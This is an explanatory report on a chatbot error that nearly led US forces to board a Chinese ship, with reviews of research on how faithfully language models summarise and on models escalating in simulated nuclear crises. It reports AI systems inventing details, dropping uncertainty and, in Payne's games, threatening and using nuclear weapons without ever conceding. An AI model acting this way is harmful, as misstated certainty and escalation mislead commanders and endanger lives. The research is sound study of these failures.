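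The Chinese government does not appear to have made any official statement about the ship, but *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, called for arrangements between China and the United States to keep technical failures from growing into security crises, and said neither side would have to share algorithms or military models. Months before CNN's report, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson had criticised the United States for "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

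### How chatbots reached American analysts

Intelligence agencies were using language models well before the war. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that wrote annotated summaries and answered follow-up questions. Osiris worked only on unclassified material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, recommended treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

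Access widened quickly after that. In December 2025 Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for military personnel. He advertised it as a way to "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The first two uses resemble what the analyst did a few months later, but nobody has established that the analyst used GenAI.mil.

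In January 2026 Hegseth published an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy". A memo announcing the strategy promised to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel leading AI models "at all classification levels". More suppliers followed. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal in February to use Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and a partnership in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

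Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that the United States has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. The Pentagon's claim of rigorous verification could still be true of some offices, but a commander who receives a report from another command cannot assume that its author followed the rules the commander knows. That problem may have arisen in this case, since the underlying intelligence came from a command in Hawaii, while US Central Command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East.

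Some intelligence officials also told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Analysts may then use the time a chatbot saves to produce more instead of checking more, as apparently happened with Maven. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, had already stressed in a report on AI in intelligence assessment that source validation applies to AI systems as much as to traditional sources.

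### Where someone could have caught the error

The false claim passed through several hands before anyone stopped it.

| Step | A check that might have worked | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst reads the chatbot's answer | Find the lines in the manifest that support it, or ask a specialist in nuclear equipment | The analyst accepted the answer |
| AI turns the answer into a report | Compare the draft with the original intelligence | The false identification stayed in |
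| The report goes out | Have a second analyst review it first | Nobody has reported whether this happened |
| Commanders read it | Ask who identified the cargo and whether another source agrees | They treated it as accurate and planned an interception |
| Forces get ready | Re-examine the evidence before aircraft take off | Officials did so only when aircraft were in the air |

The first check would have been the easiest, but its value depends on what kind of mistake the chatbot made. If the chatbot invented an item, the analyst could have found out in minutes by reading the manifest. One of CNN's sources called the error a "hallucination", which suggests something like this. But CNN's own wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", also fits a misreading of a real item. Many parts used in nuclear programmes, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium tubes, also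 have ordinary industrial uses. An analyst without technical training could have read the entry, found the chatbot's interpretation convincing and passed it on.

The claim also fitted what everyone expected. The United States was at war with Iran partly over its nuclear programme, and American forces had seized Chinese goods bound for Iran months earlier. The goods had uses in conventional weapons and were going to companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. This made another illicit shipment believable, but it was much weaker evidence for a shipment of nuclear weapons components, which is far rarer. The crew of the Vincennes also had good reasons to expect an attack when they mistook an airliner for a hostile aircraft.

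Lack of time does little to excuse the commanders. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so they would normally have had hours or days to phone the analyst and ask where the identification came from. They could have had less time if the ship was about to reach port, but its position and destination are unknown.

The officials who finally checked the report could compare it with the intelligence on the manifest, which had not passed through the system that made the error. The direct sensor data that exposed the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 was independent in the same way. Anyone who had only the finished report would have needed a reason to request that intelligence.

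### What the second use of AI removed

Neither the chatbot's first answer nor the finished report is public, so outsiders can only infer what changed between them. But officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they examined it closely, which suggests that AI's role was not obvious from the report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes it as "formatted like any other".

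Suppose, as an invented example, that the chatbot first wrote that the manifest listed aluminium tubes, which could be centrifuge parts but also had ordinary uses. If it were then asked to put this into standard report format, it might write "Vessel is transporting centrifuge components." That sentence omits both the uncertainty and the manifest entry that would let a reader judge the claim. The reader also could not tell that the chatbot had inferred this itself and that the claim had not come from an informant or an intercepted message.

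Mixing open and secret sources can make this worse. If a report cites both public records and intercepted signals, readers may assume that both support its main claim. But the records might show only the ship's route and the signals only the buyer's name, while the link to nuclear weapons comes from the chatbot alone. The link would then appear to be independently confirmed, although neither source supports it.

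Text written by a language model also hides the author's doubts. An analyst who does not understand a cargo list will often write about it awkwardly, and an experienced reader may notice, but a model writes fluently whether or not its user understands the subject. Drafting without a model can also help analysts catch their own mistakes, because someone who has to explain how they know something may realise that they do not.

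A commander who believes that a specialist identified a cargo, when a chatbot did, can trust the report far too much. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1 in 10,000 suspicious cargoes contains nuclear components, and that a specialist always recognises the real one but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. Among 10,000 cargoes, the specialist will on average flag one correctly and about one wrongly, so a flagged cargo has about a 50% chance of containing nuclear components. If a chatbot also always recognises the real one but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, it will flag about ten cargoes wrongly for each one it flags correctly, and the chance falls to about 9%.

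The format of a standard report encourages readers to trust it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes such reports as documents that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That habit was reasonable when producing one took training and effort, because its appearance was some evidence that a competent person had worked on it. Software can now produce the same appearance in seconds, so the appearance is much weaker evidence. A chatbot's guess can also be passed on without being labeled as a guess, much as the simulated attack of November 1979 was passed on without being labeled as a simulation.

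AI need not have this effect. The same software could fill in a template that requires a source for every claim and a statement of who or what drew each conclusion, and it could leave a field blank when it finds no support. The analyst's command may have had such a template. But a model asked only for a finished report may well fill gaps in the evidence with plausible claims.

### Bad analysis made faster, or a new kind of failure?

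Analysts made mistakes like this long before chatbots. In 1984, for example, the KGB's London office sent Moscow an unattributed newspaper story as strategic intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis simulation programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that there had always been bad intelligence officers, who do not question where their data came from or brief others on the uncertainty. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and Schneider said that "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see where the data came from.

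Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, who apparently accepted a machine's wrong answer, though nobody has reported what checks the analyst made. It fits the commanders much less well because, as far as they knew, they were trusting a colleague's report rather than a machine's. Warning them about automation bias would not have helped unless they knew a machine was involved.

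The argument that this is a new kind of failure rests partly on this concealment and partly on scale. A careless analyst can write only so many reports, and colleagues learn whose work to doubt. But thousands of analysts using a few similar models could make the same mistake in many offices at once. An opinion article summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that several agencies might then appear to agree when they had all relied on the same underlying model. There is no sign that this happened with the ship, but if it did happen, the usual remedy of asking a second agency would not work.

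On the available evidence, Schneider's reading of this case is more convincing. An analyst did not verify a startling claim, and commanders acted on it without asking for confirmation. These were the decisive failures, and either could have happened in 1984. AI probably made the report look better than the work behind it. A single episode known only from anonymous sources cannot show whether such errors are becoming more common. To find out, investigators would need to compare samples of AI-assisted and ordinary reports, tracing the claims in both back to their sources.

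The senators want standards strict enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can achieve that, just as none can rule out human errors. A label on every report that AI helped to write would be easy to require, but readers would soon learn very little from it if most reports carried one. Marking each statement that a model inferred, and attaching the passage it is based on, would be more useful. An officer planning to board the ship could then have seen that the nuclear claim was a chatbot's reading of a cargo list, and opened the list.

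## How faithfully language models summarise documents

The false report about the Chinese ship shows that a chatbot can mislead a command, but one case cannot establish how often this happens. Since 2025 researchers have measured how often language models distort documents. Outsiders cannot run such tests on classified files, so the figures come mainly from news, science and medicine.

### Five errors in one summary

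A faithful summary adds nothing that the source does not support and keeps its important qualifications. Suppose, as an invented example, that an intelligence file on a missile depot holds four reports:

1. An informant heard from a driver that two launchers left on Tuesday night.
2. An allied service passes on the same informant's account.
3. In a phone call intercepted on Wednesday, a mechanic complains that both launchers are still in the workshop.
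4. An analyst judges a launch this week "unlikely".

A language model condenses the file to two sentences: "Two sources report that two launchers left the depot on Tuesday night for the coast. A launch this week is possible."

| Error | In the summary | In the file |
|---|---|---|
| Added fact | "for the coast" | No report gives a destination |
| Dropped qualification | The launchers "left" | The informant had this second-hand |
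| Merged source | "Two sources" | Both accounts come from one informant |
| Changed certainty | "possible" | "unlikely" |
| Omitted contrary report | Nothing | The mechanic's call |

A suspicious reader could find the first four errors by looking up particular words in the file, but the omission of the mechanic's call leaves no words to look up. The omission is also the most damaging error here, because the call casts doubt on the whole story.

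### Summaries of scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether language models drop qualifications when they summarise research. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a summary as over-general if, unlike the original, it applied a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one original reported that a diabetes drug at two particular doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. One model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

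The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts. Each figure is the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the percentage of original abstracts with one, in percentage points.

| Model | Asked simply to summarise | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Most of the models summarised worse when told to be accurate, and nobody has established why. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

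These rates overstate the number of serious errors. They include changes such as "was associated with" to "is associated with", which would mislead few readers. But dropping limits would matter in intelligence work, where "three captured drones used this frequency" could become "the enemy's drones use this frequency". Newer systems have replaced all ten models, but several of the newer models in this sample did worse than the older ones, so improvement in other abilities does not guarantee improvement in this one.

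### Answers about the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants handle current affairs. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. They rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

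Significant problems appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), for instance when a cited page did not support the claim, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the average, with sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted somebody directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. Perplexity, for example, quoted a statement as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "remain unmet" by Turkey, when the original wording was that they "are not up for negotiation".

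The assistants had to find their own sources on the web, so the 45% is not an error rate for summaries, although people often cite it as one. Some assistants found old sources, and several still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. An analyst who gives a model a fixed file avoids errors from the web search. The raters also worked for the organisations whose journalism was at stake, which may have made them strict. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, and it may have fallen further since.

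### Results for newer models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The source material included very long documents and groups of news articles that gave conflicting information. Three people rated each summary without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They preferred the human summary to a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and on how much useful information they held, but those by GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence.

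Summaries that are fluent but less faithful are a problem for hurried readers, who can judge in seconds whether a text flows but not whether it is faithful. Still, the gap between the model and human summaries is modest. The human summaries were also polished reference texts, and a tired staff officer working at night would probably do worse.

Medical studies that count individual errors report very different rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for such studies, cites a review in which the reported rate of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low figure matches an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Clinicians in that evaluation checked 12,999 sentences and found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the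 task, the model and how errors were defined.

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), the medical study closest to intelligence work, examines how language models handle words such as "possible" and "cannot exclude". It uses 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 statements labelled by degree of certainty. Three models either summarised each document for the next doctor or rewrote it for the patient. Without special instructions, they kept the original degree of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five statements into definite ones. An explicit instruction to preserve uncertainty did not fully solve the problem.

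The exact rates are uncertain. Software labelled the statements, and reviewers found that 82% of a sample had been extracted correctly. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also small, cheap versions. But random mistakes would have weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, and Du and colleagues found a clear lean towards certainty.

Summaries of spoken material may be even less faithful. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational signs of doubt, such as hesitation. These signs are also common in intercepted phone calls.

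### When the sources disagree

A crisis file usually contains contradictions. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on sets of conflicting passages. Some sets had a correct answer, and the table shows the best score any model reached.

| Source of the conflict | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Some passages are out of date | 68.0% |
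| Some passages contain planted misinformation | 61.5% |
| One line of reasoning contains a mistake | 44.3% |

Other sets contained opposing opinions, which the models had to summarise fairly. Software judged that the passages supported 71.5% of the claims in GPT-5's summaries, 70.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 63.7% in Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The remaining claims may still be true, since a model can add background from its training, but an intelligence reader needs to know which statements came from the file.

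The models also gave more weight to whatever came first. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each passage contributed to a summary. In one task with about three passages per set, the first passage accounted for 69% of the total for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about a third if each had contributed equally. The larger models also weighted passages unevenly. If a staff officer puts the most alarming report at the top of the file, the summary may become more alarming, even though the evidence is the same.

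In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), three fairly small models wrote short reports from web pages that disagreed on subjects such as whether cats understand human emotions. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts changed this share little. It fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B.

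The researchers acknowledge that this result is weaker than it looks. When a model carefully reports that one source claims X and another claims Y, the scoring method can split that statement into two one-sided claims and count both against the model, so some of the apparent failures may be good reporting.

### Probability words in intelligence

Intelligence services have long tried to make words like "likely" clear enough that readers don't have to guess what they mean. British assessments use the Probability Yardstick, which ties each term to a range of percentages. The last column below gives the median percentage that people attached to the same words in a 2015 survey, as listed in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

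| Term | Probability Yardstick | Survey median |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | 95% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 90% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 70% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Not in the survey |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 5% |

People interpret the yardstick's upper terms within the official ranges, but they take "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" to mean lower probabilities than the yardstick assigns. An untrained reader could dismiss a danger described as "highly unlikely" when the analysts gave it a one-in-six chance.

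Intelligence services also state their confidence in a judgement, separately from its probability. The US Director of National Intelligence's guidance, reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), defines high, moderate and low confidence by the quality and quantity of the sources behind a judgement. An attack can be judged "likely" with low confidence if the only evidence comes from one untested informant. A summary that keeps "likely" but drops "low confidence" is misleading, because the reader can no longer tell how easily one new report could overturn the judgement.

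Replacing a term from this code with an ordinary synonym can change its meaning. Someone polishing a text might replace "a realistic possibility" with the similar-sounding "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies showing that people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is more severe, so "possible" may sound more alarming when the subject is a nuclear strike.

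Language models interpret words for probability roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a percentage on 11 such expressions. The models' average figures put the expressions in the same order as people's. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" a higher figure than people did. That might be an advantage, since people's figure is too low for the British scale, but the experiment did not use official definitions.

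The test gave the words without context, and context appears to matter. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others, in which models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when they rated the attached statement as true, an effect much larger than in people. A model could therefore interpret "an attack is unlikely" differently depending on what its training data suggest about the country concerned.

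A model that understands the words well may still use them carelessly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models favoured decisive answers over hedged ones. In one, models became less likely to explain a probability as the scenario became more severe, which is when a commander would most need the explanation.

### What British officials wanted to know

The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers, commissioned a study of how to present AI-based intelligence to senior officials. The study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials received fictional AI findings about a threat to an election.

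The officials scrutinised these findings much more closely than they would other intelligence. They would let AI trigger an investigation, but for a serious decision they wanted support from sources that did not depend on AI and that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why.

By contrast, some American staff in 2026 reportedly assumed that Maven would catch old intelligence. The officials in the exercise may have been more cautious because they knew that researchers were watching them and that AI had produced the findings. Commanders who read the report on the Chinese ship had no such warning.

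Most of the study's participants thought that a final report would usually need only to state that AI had been used, since the analyst remains responsible for judging the AI's reliability. Analysts would combine technical measures, such as error rates, into a single confidence rating and use it when choosing the usual probability and confidence terms. Readers with technical knowledge could ask for the details.

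This is sensible for an image classifier with a known error rate. It works less well for a language model, because one summary can contain both accurate and invented sentences, and a single rating for the whole report would not show the reader which ones to doubt. Hughes and colleagues recommended that the government write standard guidance on such caveats and set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence.

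By 2026 some officers regarded summarising as a routine use of language models. Perry's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper by a US Air Force officer that does not represent official policy, lists condensing intelligence documents among the models' uses in planning. Perry compares the models to junior lieutenants who need constant evaluation, and notes that many commanders prefer an 80% solution now to a perfect one too late. That preference is reasonable if the missing 20% is detail, but someone reading only the summary cannot tell whether it left out detail or the one report that contradicts the rest.

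### What public tests leave open

Error rates could be higher or lower on classified files than on the test material. Classified files contain code names and abbreviations that are rare in a model's training data, and some of their sources are trying to deceive. But intelligence reports also follow strict formats and use a small set of probability terms, which software could be instructed to copy exactly.

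Tests may also overstate how faithfully models summarise, because the test documents could have been in their training data. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used newly written summaries that could not have been in any model's training data, humans' lead over the models in faithfulness grew on every dataset. A commercial model would not have been trained on secret reports either.

The system on a classified network may also be an older version or have different instructions, and both affect the results. An agency could settle much of this by running the public tests on its own archives, where analysts already know which reports turned out to matter. Testing on an outside institution's data is rare even in medicine, where hospitals face far fewer barriers to sharing results than intelligence agencies do. Of 30 studies of medical summaries in the review cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only two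 tested a model this way.

### The cost of checking

A reader can check that a summary has added nothing by looking up each statement, but somebody has to read the sources to confirm that it has left out nothing important, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Hughes and colleagues warned that checking AI output by hand could use up all the time gained.

The following example uses invented assumptions to show the trade-off. A file holds 20 reports that each take three minutes to read. One of them contradicts the main conclusion, and anyone who reads it will notice. The summary takes five minutes to read and has 25 statements, each linked to its source. Following a link takes half a minute. The model leaves the contrary report out of the summary 10% of the time.

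| What the reader does | Minutes | Chance of missing the contrary report |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 20 reports | 60 | 0% |
| Reads 10 reports at random, without a summary | 30 | 50% |
| Reads only the summary | 5 | 10% |
| Reads the summary and follows every link | 17.5 | 10% |
| Reads the summary and 8 reports at random | 29 | 6% |
| Reads the summary and all 20 reports | 65 | 0% |

A reader with a full hour does better without the summary, but a reader with only half an hour does much better with it, because the alternative is to leave half the file unread. An expert who could pick out the important reports by title would do better than the 50% in the table, but would have to pick very accurately to beat 10%.

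Following the links would reveal added facts and dropped qualifications but not omissions, so a reader with half an hour has to choose which kind of error to look for.

Checking a summary saves more staff time when many people read it. If ten officers each read the whole file, they spend 600 minutes in total. If one analyst spends 65 minutes checking the summary and the ten officers then read it, the total is 115 minutes, but the officers must wait about an hour for it. Four analysts could divide the file and finish in about 20 minutes, but each would see only five reports and might miss a contradiction with the other fifteen.

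A president with seven minutes to decide has no time to check a summary, so it has to be checked before it arrives. In a missile attack, there may not be time for that either.

### Links and quotations

Links to sources help when they take the reader to the exact passage. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a small pilot study in which doctors used summaries of patient records with key details linked to the original documents. They often finished reviewing the records faster, with no loss of accuracy. The summaries followed a fixed list of questions about heart failure, so the designers had decided in advance what must not be left out. A similar list for a missile warning could include whether radar had confirmed it. Such lists work less well for unexpected information, which is a large part of intelligence.

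A link can also give false reassurance, as the EBU's sourcing figures show, and adding more links does not help by itself. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which presents a method for tying each claim to its source, includes a deliberately crude comparison that attaches a second document to every citation whether or not it supports the claim. The comparison is included because such padding can raise a system's score for using several sources. An officer who sees two citations after a sentence could likewise mistake them for independent confirmation.

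Linked summaries could help readers find more omissions if the software also listed the reports that the summary doesn't cite. If the summary in the worked example cited 16 of the 20 reports, the reader could go through the other four in 12 minutes. The list wouldn't show when the model had cited a report for a minor detail but left out its main point.

Quotations have an advantage over links because ordinary software can compare a quotation with the source letter by letter. This check would have caught the altered wording about Turkey at once, without a person or a model having to judge it. It cannot detect a quotation taken out of context. Even so, showing the original words beside the summary takes little effort and is hard to argue against for the few sentences on which a decision depends.

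The safest way to report figures may be to bypass the language model. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the instructions and had nurses confirm each note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. The system now shows the recorded values directly and uses the model for narrative text. A military system could do the same with times, positions and numbers of missiles.

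### A second model as checker

A second model can check every sentence of a summary against its sources far faster than a person can. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several such checkers with a human annotator on 492 sentences. The best disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the test set, and the worst on up to 29%. Some of those disagreements may have been the annotator's mistakes.

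Even a checker with a 10% error rate raises mostly false alarms when bad sentences are rare. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 sentences contain invented content, close to the lowest medical rate, and that the checker is wrong about 10% of both good and bad sentences. It will catch 13 or 14 of the 15 but also flag about 98 good sentences, so only about one flag in eight will be correct. A missile warning system with a low threshold has the same weakness, though a false alarm from the checker takes only a minute's reading to dismiss.

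A model can also use a checker's findings to revise its own text. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues tested this on questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered from web pages, looked for conflicts between its answer and the pages, and answered again. Among the answers where it found conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of 50 wrong ones and made 5 of 171 right ones wrong. GPT-4.1 Mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and made 8 of 207 right ones wrong.

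This is the most encouraging result for any remedy based on models, but the questions were multiple choice, and answering those is much easier than repairing a summary. For one of the spoiled answers, a model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and only its import and sale are banned, then switched to a wrong answer because several pages contradicted it. An adversary could exploit this by planting the same false story in several places.

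Two models provide independent confirmation only if they tend to make different mistakes. If each independently misses 10% of contrary reports, both will miss 1% of them. If the second model misses 60% of the reports that the first one missed, both will miss 6%. Nobody has published a measurement of this overlap for intelligence files, but there are reasons to expect some. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that models from different companies wrote in a strikingly similar style, and other researchers have found that models overrate text that resembles their own. Yang and colleagues found the preference for early passages across the models they tested.

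Some of that overlap should be avoidable. The second model could come from another company, receive the reports in reverse order and look only for evidence against the main conclusion, without seeing the first model's summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) tested another approach, which is to extract and combine the sources' positions before any model writes. This gave more stable and faithful summaries across several families of models, and would also leave analysts a list of positions to check. In the invented depot file, that list would have included the mechanic's call.

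## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

Some tests measure how accurately a model summarizes a file. Other experiments make the model an adviser, or even a commander, in a fictional crisis and record its choices.

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight fictional nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Their policy brief for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes the models' behaviour as escalatory and hard to predict. GPT-4-Base escalated most. Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that it was the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated US-China crisis to both models and national security experts. The models'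 choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the two studies now matter mainly for the designs that later researchers built on.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known of the newer experiments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

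Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models saw the 30 options only as words, while Payne scored each option on a scale hidden from them.

| Score | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
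| 0 | Return forces to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic and economic pressure, then conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, a test explosion and threats against enemy forces |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 to 725 | Wider nuclear strikes |
| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

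The side with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead ended the game. Any action scoring 125 or above carried a 5% to 15% risk of an "accident", in which the software raised the action by one to three steps and the opponent saw only the result.

In 20 of the 21 games at least one side reached 450 or above, and in 16 at least one side reached 850. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

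Press coverage blurred these levels, which was easy to do because the two sides exchanged nuclear signals in 95% of games and the same share reached 450. A release from King's College London described models threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* referred to strikes rather than threats. The scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike, so a game can pass 450 on threats alone. Payne reports that models made such threats three times without using nuclear weapons, so slightly fewer than the 20 games that reached 450 may have included a nuclear strike.

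The Tom's Hardware article *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* also reported three strategic strikes. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and the software's accident rule raised it to 1,000. The original choices were a final warning (950) in one game and multiple tactical strikes (725) in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an imminent first strike.

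Payne's own summary for general readers contains a similar slip. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) writes that opponents de-escalated after 25% of tactical nuclear strikes, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) has the same figure. In the paper, 25% is the rate for all 268 nuclear-level actions, including those that were only signals. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

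The rules help to explain the results. A player gained territory by escalating more than the opponent and lost it by holding back, and casualties did not affect the result. Threats against cities also gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The absence of concessions is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it first appears. But the rules cannot explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

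### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won. The table leaves out wins in games a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action score without a deadline | Average action score with a deadline |
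|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much with a deadline. Its median peak rose from 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. It reached 450 or above in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of its six appearances without one. Two of those six appearances were the two sides of its game against itself. In a contest over mining rights, GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon on the final turn and won. Its reasoning for that turn included the words "there is no future turn to recover".

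GPT-5.2 had fewer turns left in which to recover from losing, but no less time to answer. That pressure differs from the pressure on a president who has seven minutes to decide. The games therefore show how a model may act when it has a last chance to avoid losing, but they are not evidence that models reason worse when someone needs a quick reply.

The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, and Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadline and story. One scenario included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered". The mining scenario had no such language, but GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games there, compared with 125 to 450 in games without a deadline. This is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered, although it comes from only two games.

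### 380,000 answers to nuclear questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short scenarios instead of a long game, which yielded far more data. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to some versions produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

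In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

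This looks very different from Payne's 20 games out of 21, partly because a game includes many decisions that could lead to a nuclear strike. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in rules, scenarios and models.

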